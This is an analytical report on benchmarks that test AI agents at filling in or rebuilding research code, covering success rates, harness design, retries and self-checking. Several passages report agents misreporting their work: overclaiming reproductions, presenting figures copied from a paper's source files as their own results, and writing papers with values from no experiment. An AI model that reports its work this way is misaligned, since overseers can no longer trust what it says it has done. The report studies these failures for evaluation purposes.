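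The same formula gives a very different picture for a stronger agent:

| Success with one function missing | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36.5% | 13.3% | 4.9% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 49% | 34% | 24% | 17% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 59% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% | 77% |

The rapid fall in Kim and colleagues' results may therefore be due more to the low starting point than to any extra difficulty in writing several functions. Current models might solve 90% of the samples at n = 1, which is a plausible guess given what happened on CORE-Bench. If so, and if errors are independent, they would solve 59% when five functions are removed. A run on 100 samples would measure that rate to within about ten points, so a score of 40% would be clear evidence of extra difficulty. Rerunning the benchmark with newer models would thus test the explanation much better than the original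 experiments did.

### Two problems with squaring the average

Squaring the average success rate assumes that every function is equally hard. Suppose instead that Claude 3.7 Sonnet can always write 31 of the 85 functions (which gives the same 36.5%) and can never write the other 54. It then passes a pair only if both functions are among the 31. If these are spread evenly over the four papers, with eight in each of three papers and seven in the fourth, the number of solvable pairs is

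C(8, 2) + C(8, 2) + C(8, 2) + C(7, 2) = 28 + 28 + 28 + 21 = 105,

or 10.7% of the 977. If all 31 belong to Rao and colleagues' paper, there are C(31, 2) = 465 solvable pairs, or about 48%. No function makes another harder in either case. The predictions differ only because a pair always comes from a single paper, so an agent does better on pairs when its successes are concentrated in one.

The simple prediction of 13.3% is near the bottom of that range. Some papers are probably easier than others, so the right prediction is probably higher and the shortfall bigger than it looks in the table. Separate scores for each paper at n = 1 would narrow the range a lot.

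The other problem is that some failures affect the whole run rather than one function. For instance, an agent may report its numbers in the wrong format, which can happen only once per run however many functions are missing. If 20% of runs fail for such reasons, an agent that succeeds 36.5% of the time overall must get a single function right 45.6% of the time. Its predicted success rate on two functions is then 0.8 × 0.456², or 16.6%, and the observed 9.6% is again further below the prediction.

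Both corrections suggest that removing a second function lowered success more than independent errors can explain. They don't establish this, because 16.6% is still inside the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and because the number of functions removed is not the only thing that changes between n = 1 and n = 2.

### What else changes with n

The limits on a run stay the same however many functions are missing. An agent has 50 steps and $1 to write one missing function, but only ten steps and 20 cents each for five. The practical difference is smaller, because some work, such as reading the paper, is needed only once. But debugging also takes longer. A Python program normally stops at its first error, so if three of the five new functions crash, the agent may need to run the experiment three times to find all the errors, within the same 30 minutes. Some of the failures when more functions are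 missing could be due to agents running out of time or money.

The average number of test results per sample also rises, from 6.08 at n = 1 to 8.69 at n = 2, and reaches 11.55 at larger n. This gives correct code more chances to miss the 5% margin, but the effect is probably small compared with the fall in success from 36.5% to 9.6%. If each result had a 98% chance of meeting the margin, correct code would pass 88% of the time with 6.08 results, 84% with 8.69 and 79% with 11.55. A larger set of tests can also catch subtle mistakes that a smaller one would miss, which makes scores at higher n more trustworthy but harder to compare with those at lower n.

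If Kim and colleagues drew evenly from the pool, the mix of papers also shifts heavily towards Rao and colleagues' as n rises. That could also explain why the number of tests rises, if experiments on Rao and colleagues' code produce more numbers than the others. Kim and colleagues don't explain in their instructions how they weighted the draw, but each sample's identifier in their dataset includes its paper and masked functions, so anyone with the files can count the samples from each paper and recalculate the scores with equal weights.

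The samples also overlap. The 94 pairs are drawn from only 85 functions, so each function appears in more than two pairs on average. If the agent can't write a function, it fails every pair that includes it. The results are therefore less certain than those from 94 separate tasks would be, and the true intervals are somewhat wider than those in the table.

The overlap matters more as n rises, because a few very hard functions can make most of the samples fail. If Rao and colleagues' code had ten functions that an agent could never write, 86% of the possible sets of five from that paper would include at least one of them. The agent would fail on those sets even if it could write the other 23 functions perfectly in any combination. Repeated attempts help to distinguish such failures from random mistakes.

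A benchmark builder could remove most of these complications by nesting the tasks. For each paper, the builder would put the functions in a random order, then mask the first, the first two, and so on up to five. The test experiments would stay the same, and the limits would grow with the number of masked functions. The agent would also attempt each of the five functions alone. If it could reliably write functions A and B separately but not together, the difficulty would have to come from the combination.

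### Success on longer tasks

Researchers have also studied this question outside AutoExperiment, usually by measuring how success changes with task length. METR, which evaluates AI models, introduced a standard measure called the "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It timed human experts on software tasks, then estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model has a 50% chance of success. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Frontier models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

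The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a constant failure rate could describe how success falls beyond and below the horizon. The agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human work that the task contains, so its success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T),

where T is the time horizon. With a horizon of 110 minutes, an agent would complete 71% of 55-minute tasks and 25% of 220-minute tasks. Doubling the length always squares the success rate, so this is the pⁿ formula again with minutes in place of functions.

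OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) allows a rough check, using figures on how the company's own researchers use agents. The agents' success rates below are as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
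| Four to eight hours, if doubling the length squared the success rate | 5% | 21% |

Success did fall with length, but by much less than a constant failure rate predicts. In AutoExperiment it fell by slightly more than predicted.

One likely reason is that the tasks varied a lot in difficulty for an agent. Suppose agents had a 95% chance on 40% of the shorter tasks and a 13% chance on the rest, for an average of 46%. Squaring each chance separately gives an average of 37% for tasks twice as long, close to the 35% that OpenAI found. This is plausible because reported success rates differ far more between kinds of work than between the two lengths of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents had a 79% success rate at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the stage at which a trained model answers requests.

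The researchers also chose which tasks to give to agents, and presumably held back long ones that they expected to go wrong. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better choices about what to delegate may account for part of the improvement. The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need, as OpenAI explained in an earlier report with the same main title, from September. An AI classifier judged the outcomes in that report, and the graphs left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. In the six months before it, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The figures are useful for judging how much work OpenAI can hand over, but they are a poor test of any formula.

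*EXP-Bench* (Kon et al., 2026), which tests agents on whole research experiments, reports results closer to AutoExperiment's. Agents scored 20–35% on separate aspects, such as the design of the experiment or the correctness of the code, but succeeded on only 0.5% of complete, executable experiments. An agent with a 20% chance of meeting each of three independent requirements would meet all three 0.8% of the time, so multiplication alone would account for most of the drop. This comparison is loose because a score on one aspect isn't necessarily the probability of getting that aspect fully right.

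### MirrorCode and the rebuilding of whole programs

If errors simply multiplied, an agent would have to be almost perfect on each function to complete a project with hundreds of them. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR and launched in June 2026, tests agents on projects of that size. The agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code, and the new version has to print exactly what the original prints. The 25 programs include command-line utilities, data tools and programming-language interpreters. As in AutoExperiment, one wrong result fails the task, but MirrorCode tasks have hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, the agent can't see 34% of them, so it can't pass by storing the expected outputs.

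Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need between two and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests but still failed under the all-or-nothing rule, which is harsh on a project this large.

At the average length of AutoExperiment's functions, 16,000 lines would be about 600 functions. To have even a 50% chance of writing 600 independent functions without a mistake, an agent would need to get each one right 99.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 is much stronger than the models that Kim and colleagues tested, but it is unlikely to write code that reliably on the first try. It probably made many mistakes and then found and fixed them.

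Epoch AI's MirrorCode lets agents run the original program with any input, compare its output with their own, and score their code on the visible tests as often as they want. Agents also get far more time and money. One of the largest tasks ran for 19 days and cost $2,600, while an AutoExperiment run ends after 30 minutes or $1.

Larger programs are still harder for agents to rebuild. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. In the newsletter Import AI (2026), the benchmark's developers estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Memorisation may have raised these scores, because the original programs are open source and models have probably seen their code in training.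 It is unlikely to be the main explanation, though, because agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation in Epoch AI's screening and failed on some that did.

Rebuilding a program from its behaviour is a different task from writing code to match a paper, and MirrorCode can't show how AutoExperiment's scores would change with newer models. But it suggests that the pⁿ formula applies mainly to mistakes the agent can't detect. In AutoExperiment, these are mostly mistakes that change a number without causing a crash. They stay in the code, and each additional function the agent has to write is another chance to make one.

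## What helps an agent fill in missing code

An agent that can run its code at least finds out when the code crashes. Kim and colleagues measured how much this helps, along with the value of the paper's text, different ways of searching the repository, and repeated attempts. The models again date from 2024 and early 2025, and many of the comparisons are small.

### Running the code and repairing it

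The simplest harness tested retrieves code from the repository, has the model write what is missing, and runs the experiment, always in that order. In the standard harness, the model chooses its own steps, so it can read an error message, change the code and try again. With one function missing, GPT-4o passed 8.3% of the samples with the fixed sequence and 35.3% when it chose its own steps. For o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, the figures were 27.8% and 33.3%.

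First attempts crashed 69.4% of the time, so a harness that allows only one attempt rejects a lot of code that may need only a small fix. In 29.1% of runs the agent got its code working after a crash, and in 18.6% the repaired code was also correct, so roughly a third of the repaired programs ran but gave a wrong result. If both percentages are shares of all runs, about half of the agent's passes came after a crash.

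Error repair still matters in newer systems. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes an agent system that carries out research projects from hypothesis to written paper. With automatic error repair, the system completed projects on all ten test topics. Without it, the system completed six, even with three attempts at each, because a run ended at the first error it couldn't recover from.

### Most of the comparisons probably used 36 samples

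Kim and colleagues don't state how many samples they used for several of these comparisons, but judging from the percentages, 36 is by far the most likely number. GPT-4o's 8.3% can't come from all 85 samples with one function missing, because seven passes would be 8.2% and eight would be 9.4%. Seven different rates in the comparisons don't fit 85 samples. Of the sample sizes up to 85, only 36 and 72 could produce all seven rates, and with 72, all seven pass counts would have to be even, which is unlikely.

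| Setup | Success rate | Count that fits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fixed sequence | 8.3% | 3 of 36 |
| GPT-4o, free choice of steps | 35.3% | 30 of 85 |
| o3-mini, fixed sequence | 27.8% | 10 of 36 |
| o3-mini, free choice of steps | 33.3% | 12 of 36 |
| No code retrieved | 13.9% | 5 of 36 |
| Syntax-tree search | 33.3% | 12 of 36 |
| All code provided | 36.1% | 13 of 36 |
| Embedding search | 41.7% | 15 of 36 |

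If this is right, GPT-4o's two scores come from different sets of samples, and the set of 36 may have been harder or easier than average. Elsewhere, Kim and colleagues report 38.9% for GPT-4o in its standard setup, which would be 14 of 36. If these are the same 36 samples, the fair comparison is 3 passes against 14. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the benefit for GPT-4o looks real.

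o3-mini gains only two samples, from 10 passes to 12. This difference is too small to show much, including whether a model that reasons before answering needs less debugging.

Kim and colleagues tested combinations of prompting methods and ways of showing the model the history of its run. The best combination's lead over the second best had a p-value of 0.243, meaning that two equally good setups would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Anyone running the benchmark could reasonably choose between the two on cost.

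### With one function missing, the paper hardly matters

In this benchmark about turning papers into code, taking away the paper made almost no difference at n = 1. The success rate was 35.3% with the paper (30 of 85 samples) and 34.1% without it (29 of 85). With so few samples, the paper could still raise the success rate by as much as 15 percentage points.

This is probably because the rest of the repository contains much of the same information. Suppose only the RRR loss from Rao and colleagues' paper is missing. The agent still has the function's name and description, the code that calls it, and the other losses, such as L₁ and Energy, which also compare an attribution map with the boxes around objects. It could copy the structure of one of these losses and change the formula. It may not need the paper for the formula either, since the RRR loss comes from earlier research that a language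 model may well have seen in training.

If the other losses and the function that prepares the boxes are also missing, most of these clues disappear, and the paper becomes the best remaining description of the method. Kim and colleagues found that agents without the paper failed completely by n = 4, which fits this explanation.

However, independent errors could also explain the failures at n = 4. With a 34.1% success rate on single functions, the chance of getting all four right would be only 1.4% if errors were independent.

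Random masking also leaves most of the clues in place. If four of the 33 functions in Rao and colleagues' code are masked at random, any given neighbour of a masked function has only a 3 in 32 chance, or about 9%, of being masked too. So the loss of neighbouring code can explain the failures only if a typical function depends on several neighbours.

The n = 1 setting therefore mostly measures the ability to infer a function from the code around it. That ability is useful in ordinary programming, but it is weak evidence that an agent can understand a method from a paper. To test that understanding, a benchmark builder could mask related functions together, such as all of the losses, instead of choosing functions at random. The builder could also run every task with and without the paper. This comparison would be much more informative with current models than with earlier ones, because an agent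 that solves most samples at n = 4 has more room for its score to fall when the paper is removed.

### Finding the relevant code

Taking away the code did much more damage than taking away the paper. With no code retrieved from the repository, the success rate was 13.9%. Kim and colleagues compared this with three ways of providing code:

- **All of the code.** The model gets the whole repository, which scored 36.1%. It can't miss anything relevant, but a long input uses up the budget sooner.
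- **Syntax-tree search.** The harness parses the code into its functions and classes, so that the model can look up a definition by name. This scored 33.3%.
- **Embedding search.** The harness turns each piece of code into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar pieces getting similar numbers, and retrieves the pieces closest to a query. This scored 41.7%.

An agent that sees a call to a function it doesn't recognise can look up the name in the syntax tree. Embedding search should be more likely to help when the agent wants an example to follow but doesn't know its name. For instance, a query about penalising attributions outside a box might return the L₁ loss.

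With only 36 samples, the results can't show which retrieval method is best. Scores of 36.1% and 41.7% correspond to 13 and 15 passes, and the best and worst of the three methods differ by three samples. All three beat no retrieval by at least seven samples, so it is fairly safe to say that agents need to see some of the surrounding code. Modern coding harnesses let an agent search and open files, so a builder today would rarely have to choose one of these methods.

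### More reasoning and more steps

Giving a model more room to reason has mixed effects on CORE-Bench. The leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* gives scores for several models at different reasoning settings, each in two harnesses. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 35.6% and 26.7% at its high setting, against 17.8% and 15.6% at its low one. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% and 33.3% at its high setting, against 51.1% and 35.6% without it. Most of these scores come from single runs on 45 tasks, so the drop from 51.1% to 42.2% is a difference of only four tasks. Claude's "high" setting is also just 4,096 tokens of reasoning, which is little by current standards.

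Extra steps help only if the agent uses them well. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared three harnesses on PaperBench, which gives partial credit for replicating a paper from scratch. BasicAgent is a simple loop, IterativeAgent keeps the model working for longer, and AiScientist is their own system.

| Harness | Score with Gemini 3 Flash | Cost per paper | Score with GLM-5 | Cost per paper |
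|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicAgent | 19.3% | $6.25 | 22.6% | $4.90 |
| IterativeAgent | 20.6% | $27.44 | 22.4% | $54.90 |
| AiScientist | 30.5% | $15.67 | 33.7% | $12.20 |

With GLM-5, an open-weight model, IterativeAgent cost eleven times as much as BasicAgent and scored slightly lower. More work alone clearly wasn't enough.

Agents also often stop before they have to. Salunkhe and colleagues found that failed attempts on RECLAIM, the benchmark that includes papers without any released code, used an average of 29% of their GPU time allowance. Raising the limit wouldn't have helped most of those runs, although AutoExperiment's tighter limits may matter more.

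### Five attempts instead of one

Letting GPT-4o try each sample five times raised its success rate from 35.3% (Pass@1) to 48.2% (Pass@5). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 31.8% to 42.2%.

These gains are small compared with what GPT-4o would get if it had an independent 35.3% chance of success on every attempt at every function. Its Pass@5 would then be 1 − 0.647⁵, or 89%. Instead, it failed all five attempts on 44 of the 85 functions and succeeded on about 73% of its attempts at the other 41.

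This helps explain the results when two functions are missing. If the 44 hard functions are spread evenly over the four papers, about 77% of all pairs include at least one of them. Most of GPT-4o's failures on pairs would then come from a function it could rarely or never write, and more attempts would fix few of those failures.

A researcher who wants to use an agent's work also needs to know which of the five attempts is right. Pass@5 assumes that someone can tell, as AutoExperiment's scorer can because it has the reference result. Kim and colleagues had a model choose among its own attempts without that result, and it recovered part of the gain. Attempts that crash are easy to discard, but it is much harder to choose between two that run and give different numbers. Agreement between attempts is some evidence that they are correct, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two human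 programmers, because the same model may misread the same equation each time.

### Do better harnesses still help stronger models?

AiScientist's scores suggest that a more elaborate harness can help agents reproduce papers. In this system, a coordinating agent assigns work to specialist agents that read the paper, plan, write code and run experiments. The specialists record their plans, failures and results in shared files, so an agent that starts work hours later can see what the others have tried. AiScientist beat both of the simpler harnesses it was compared with on all 20 PaperBench papers, with both models. That result is hard to attribute to chance, even though few evaluations were repeated because grading all 20 papers once cost about $832.

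Chen and colleagues also ran the system without the shared files. Its PaperBench score with GLM-5 fell by 6.4 points, more than half of its lead over the simpler harnesses. On a set of machine-learning competitions, removing the files hardly affected whether the system produced a valid entry, but the share of entries that won a medal fell from 82% to 50%. The files seem to help mainly with improving on a first working version. They would probably help less in an AutoExperiment run, which lasts at most 30 minutes, than in a 24-hour PaperBench run.

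A good harness can make up for a weaker model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 29.5% in Codex, lower than both AiScientist scores. *EvoMaster* (2026) reports a larger spread on Code-Dev, a version of PaperBench that grades the code without running it. The EvoMaster system scored 74.4%, Codex 49.1% and two other harnesses less than 40%. The gap reflects the harness only if all four ran the same model. On a different test, in which agents have to improve a language model by further training, Codex came out ahead, 15.9% to 13.8%, so the best harness may depend on the kind of research work.

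On CORE-Bench, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code helped some models but hurt another. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the switch raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%, Sonnet 4.5's from 44% to 62%, and Sonnet 4's from 33% to 47%, but lowered Opus 4.1's by almost ten points. Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

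METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no such jump on general software tasks. Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. When METR repeatedly resampled its data to estimate uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own harness in only 14.5% of the samples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

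This makes it less likely that Opus 4.5 needs Claude Code to do well, and more likely that something about CORE-Agent hurt its performance. But Opus 4.6 later solved all the corrected CORE-Bench tasks in CORE-Agent, so that can't be a general problem for strong models. When testing agents on research code, it makes sense to try each model in at least two harnesses, one of them simple. An elaborate harness seems most likely to help on long projects, where an agent has to remember what it has already tried.

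### Checking early and checking late

An agent has to test its own work to catch mistakes that change a number without causing an error. In RECLAIM, the most common mistake in how agents worked was rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, which was the main failure in 63 of 400 runs. Salunkhe and colleagues found this mistake less often in the two strongest agents than in the two weakest. Successful agents that had to rebuild something usually checked the new part against a number in the paper before running the full experiment.

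Short trial runs were a much weaker sign of success. They appeared in 45 of the 73 successful runs (62%) and 148 of the 299 failed ones (49%) that the team classified. A trial run shows that the code runs from start to finish, but code with a wrong formula can do that too.

An agent in AutoExperiment doesn't have the paper's numbers, but it could test a function on an example small enough to work out by hand. For the RRR loss, testing on the four-pixel picture described earlier would reveal a wrong normalisation with a few lines of code and no training. The check wouldn't catch a misread formula, since the agent would make the same mistake when working out the answer by hand.

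When an agent checks its work may matter as much as whether it does. *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns improvements to a harness from a few long runs. The self-checks it kept all act early. For example, one makes the agent write down what must stay true, and a test for it, before it edits any code. The system also tried reviewing every finished answer. On one memory test, these reviews broke nine correct answers and fixed five wrong ones, and on another they broke six and fixed two. Those counts are small, and if reviews were equally likely to break or fix an answer, a split at least as uneven as the combined 15 to 7 would occur about 13% of the time. None of the tests involved replicating a paper, but the result fits earlier research in which language models often made their answers worse by reconsidering them without new information.

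Agents are unreliable judges of their own finished work, sometimes claiming too much success and sometimes too little. In RECLAIM, agents claimed success in 128 runs, while the separate model that graded them confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed.

Some researchers don't leave the final check to the agent. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, report that an agent with only a prompt often stops after replicating part of a paper, or counts a figure copied from the paper's source files as its own result. Their workflow makes the agent list every claim it has to replicate and record the run behind each result. A separate program accepts a claim only once the records are complete, and it compares files to catch copied figures. In 12 runs on four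 papers, the agents completed all 158 claims they had listed.

That perfect score is less impressive because the agents chose the claims and set the standard for matching each one. Hans and Bilionis also didn't report how the same agents would have done without the workflow. *AutoResearchClaw* includes such a comparison on its ten topics. When the researchers switched off the component that checks reported numbers against recorded measurements, the number of papers judged acceptable rose from three to five, but three of those five contained values that appeared in no experiment record.

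## Removing a paper's whole contribution

Masking functions at random, as Kim and colleagues did, lets a benchmark builder control how much code is missing but not what that code does. One sample might lack a loss function central to the paper, and another a routine that only prepares the data. To test whether an agent can supply a paper's new idea, a builder can instead delete all the code that implements it.

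Removing a paper's whole contribution takes out related functions together, so the agent can't infer one from the others, as it often can when only one function is missing. But someone has to decide which code counts as the contribution, and most papers then supply one task instead of thousands. The difficulty also can't be raised step by step, as it can be with n.

The builder also has to choose whether the agent should match the paper's results, beat them, or only beat the older methods used for comparison. The same code can meet one of these goals and fail another.

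### FrontierCS 2

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to do better than the original authors. It has 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, from databases to robotics, including nine tasks about machine learning and six about the systems that run it. For every task except an original code-breaking challenge, the team took code that a paper's authors had released, removed the part containing the paper's contribution, and kept that part as the reference code.

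One task comes from SVG-EAR, a method for generating video faster. AI video generators spend most of their time on attention, a calculation that compares each piece of the video with the others. SVG-EAR groups similar pieces into clusters and estimates most of the comparisons from cluster averages. It does a fixed amount of exact calculation, on the pairs of clusters where the estimate would be furthest off.

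Mang and colleagues deleted the main class for this method and three of its routines. The routines average the clusters, choose the pairs, and compute the chosen pairs while estimating the rest. The repository still declares and calls the missing functions, so the agent knows where its code belongs, much as in AutoExperiment. The agent may edit only the files that held the deleted code.

The agent has five hours and gets the repository, but not the paper or web access. Each time it submits a patch (a set of code changes), a separate program called the judge returns a score on a development suite based on the paper's experiments. The judge also reports how many test cases met each threshold, but not how the authors' code scored. The agent can have up to 25 patches scored on SVG-EAR, and the limit on other tasks ranges from 3 to 100. At the end, the agent picks one patch, which the judge runs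 on a hidden final suite with new cases, such as different random seeds or input graphs.

To pass, the patch has to meet a threshold on every measure in every test case. SVG-EAR has four thresholds, all relative to the authors' code:

- The time to generate a clip must be at most 0.96 times as long.
- PSNR, which measures pixel error in decibels, must stay within 0.25 dB.
- SSIM, which compares the local structure of two images, must stay within 0.01.
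- LPIPS, which compares two images using a neural network, must stay within 0.005.

"Beating" the authors here therefore means being at least 4% faster with almost the same picture quality. PSNR is 10 log₁₀(P²/E), where P is the largest possible pixel value and E is the mean squared error, so a drop of 0.25 dB means that E is about 6% higher (a factor of 10^0.025).

Mang and colleagues ran 12 agents once on each task. Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%), and every other agent passed fewer than half. There were 16 tasks that no agent passed. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is wide, from about 44% to 71%, because it had only 48 runs.

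By early December 2026 the leaderboard covered 20 models. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 still led with 28 passes. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had 26 each, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 24, GPT-6 Astra had 22, and no other model had more than 11.

Argon's score of 26 doesn't match the original evaluation, in which it passed at most 23 tasks. Its provider refused two of the runs, which counted as failures, but passing both would have raised its total to at most 25. The most likely explanation is that someone reran the model. In any case, a lead of two tasks is too small to show that Claude Opus 5.5 is better than the Gemini models.

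### Why a higher score can still be a failure

The judge also scores each final patch from 0 to 100 on a task-specific scale. Most runs that scored higher than the authors' code still failed, because a strength in one area can offset a weakness in another when both count toward a single score.

KV Compaction, a task about shrinking the stored data that a language model uses to answer questions about an article, shows how this can happen. If the agent's version stores the same amount of data as the authors', its score on each article is

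100 × a × (0.75 + 0.25e), with e = 0.5 + log₁₀(r) / 6,

where a is the share of questions answered correctly, r is the speed relative to the authors' code, and e can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose the authors' code answers 80% of the questions correctly. Its r is 1, so it scores 70. A version that is ten times faster but answers only 77% correctly scores 70.6. It has the higher score, but it could fail a threshold on accuracy. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score on a task with 24 test articles, apparently this one, and failed because of two of them.

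No agent passed SVG-EAR, but GPT-6 Astra came close. It kept the authors' design, but its code regularly measured the error on a small sample instead of predicting it. It also corrected a bias in the authors' estimates. Its code ran faster than the authors' code on every clip, and its output was, on average, closer to the full calculation's output. It failed on image quality in two clips.

The strict rule stops an agent from trading one measured quality for another, but it can't prevent drawbacks that nobody measures. In the BBQ task, agents design a circuit that decides which network packet to send next. Claude Opus 5.5 passed with the fastest circuit, but on the largest test its circuit was also the biggest of the three that passed, and its design can't handle queues as large as those the original was built for. Neither the pass rule nor the score counts circuit size. Mang and colleagues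 recommend that benchmarks report such drawbacks alongside the pass.

### Comparing FrontierCS 2 with AutoExperiment

| | AutoExperiment | FrontierCS 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing code | One to five functions | The paper's contribution |
| Goal | Come within 5% of the authors' code | Beat the authors' code |
| Paper | Provided, without its numerical results | Not provided |
| Feedback | Output of the agent's own runs | The same, plus a score for each patch |
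| Time limit | 30 minutes | Five hours |
| Best agent's model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Best result | 36.5% with one function missing | 58% |

The FrontierCS 2 results make it very unlikely that the near-zero scores with five functions missing reflect a lasting limit on agents. Current agents can write several related functions in an unfamiliar repository and get better results than the authors did. But the 58% can't be converted into an AutoExperiment score, because almost everything in the table differs, and so does the spending. Faisal puts the model fees for testing Claude Opus 5.5 on all 48 tasks at about $1,000, or $21 per task, while an AutoExperiment run stops at $1.

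The two pass rules can also give opposite results. An agent that restored the original SVG-EAR code exactly would pass under AutoExperiment's rule but fail in FrontierCS 2, because its code would be no faster. Recalling the original code from training therefore isn't enough to pass in FrontierCS 2. A version that was 10% faster with the same picture quality would pass in FrontierCS 2, but it would fail under AutoExperiment's rule if running time were one of the test results, because the margin is 5%.

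Every agent may have failed the same 16 tasks because the authors' code is hard to improve on, not because it is hard to write. A benchmark builder could tell these cases apart by also recording whether each patch performs at least as well as the authors' code.

A pass in FrontierCS 2 also doesn't show that an agent can follow a paper, because the agent never sees one. Its solution may be quite different from the published one. QuarterPIR, for example, is a method for looking up a database entry without revealing to the server which entry it was. In the published version, every reply includes values that the client rarely needs. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced them with two checksums, a technique used to recover data from failed disks, and made each lookup 27% smaller. This looks like an improvement on the published method, although Faisal writes that agents in this benchmark rebuild known contributions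 and don't invent new ones.

### Withholding the method or the experimental plan

In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), the agent has to come up with its own method. The researchers started with 1,387 papers that major conferences had highlighted in 2025, narrowed them to 90 with the help of GPT-5, and chose five by hand. They removed the new method and any hint of it from each paper's repository, but kept the data, the evaluation scripts and the baselines, which are the older methods the new one was meant to beat. When they put the new method back, they got close to the published scores, so the remaining code worked.

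The five papers provide 39 sub-tasks, most of which apply the same method to different datasets or settings. An agent can search the web for material from before October 2024, but the researchers blocked 160 addresses related to the papers. With 12 hours and $10 per run, an agent using GPT-5 completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. It beat the strongest baseline on a paper's main sub-task in one of 15 runs.

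That one success was on a paper about explaining predictions from time series, such as sensor readings. It depended on averaging two measures:

| | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest baseline | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| Authors' method | 0.463 | 0.602 |
| Agent's best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |

Higher scores are better on both measures. The agent did much better than the authors on the first but worse than the baseline on the second, so it would have failed under a rule like FrontierCS 2's.

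Most runs scored worse than the baseline code they started from. Garikaparthi and colleagues divide each score by that of the original paper's method, and GPT-5 averaged 0.39 when runs with no valid result count as zero. An agent that submitted the baselines unchanged would have averaged about 0.95.

In a variant closer to replication, the agent got a short description of the paper's idea, without code or settings. On a paper about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's implementation reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the baseline and 88.0% for the original method. On a paper about generating extra training data for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), the agent described the method correctly in its plan, but the generator it wrote never produced any data. Its final score was 71, compared with about 4,100 for the original method.

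Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle than finding one. That is probably right, since no run with a hint beat the baseline. But the hints may have helped somewhat, because the average score rose from 0.39 to 0.53 and the share of completed sub-tasks from 26.5% to 56.2%. Each paper apparently had only one run with a hint, which is too few to tell whether hints helped, because scores varied enormously between runs. Claude Opus 5.5 is also about a year newer than GPT-5, so the gap between its 58% and GPT-5's one success in 15 is weak evidence of which benchmark is harder.

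EXP-Bench withholds the experimental plan as well as some of the code. Kon et al. drew its 461 tasks from 51 papers. Each task provides a research question and incomplete starter code, and the agent has to form a hypothesis, design an experiment, write the missing code, run it and analyse the results. An agent could write correct code and still fail by making the wrong comparison, a mistake that AutoExperiment rules out by providing the run command. The 0.5% success rate on complete experiments therefore reflects much more than the ability to fill in missing code.

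### FeatureBench, with and without the surrounding code

None of these benchmarks isolates how much the rest of a repository helps. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this for general software in *FeatureBench*. They took 200 features from 24 Python projects, such as the data-analysis library pandas. In one setting, the agent rebuilds a feature inside its repository, and in the other, it writes the feature from scratch without the repository. In both, it gets a description of the feature and the names, inputs and outputs of the functions that other code will call.

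The deletion is mostly automatic. A program runs a file of unit tests (short checks of one piece of code) and traces which functions they use. It then removes those functions, except any that a sample of tests for other features also use. A benchmark builder could use the same method to find the code behind a paper's contribution, but research repositories often have no unit tests.

In the first setting, the missing code averages 790 lines and 29 functions, about six times the length of five average AutoExperiment functions. An agent succeeds only if its code passes every test of the missing feature and doesn't break the other features the scorer checks.

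| Agent | Solved inside the repository | Solved with the repository gone | Average share of tests passed, inside | Average share of tests passed, gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex in Codex | 13.9% | 5.9% | 43.0% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 11.4% | 8.8% | 43.6% | 41.9% |
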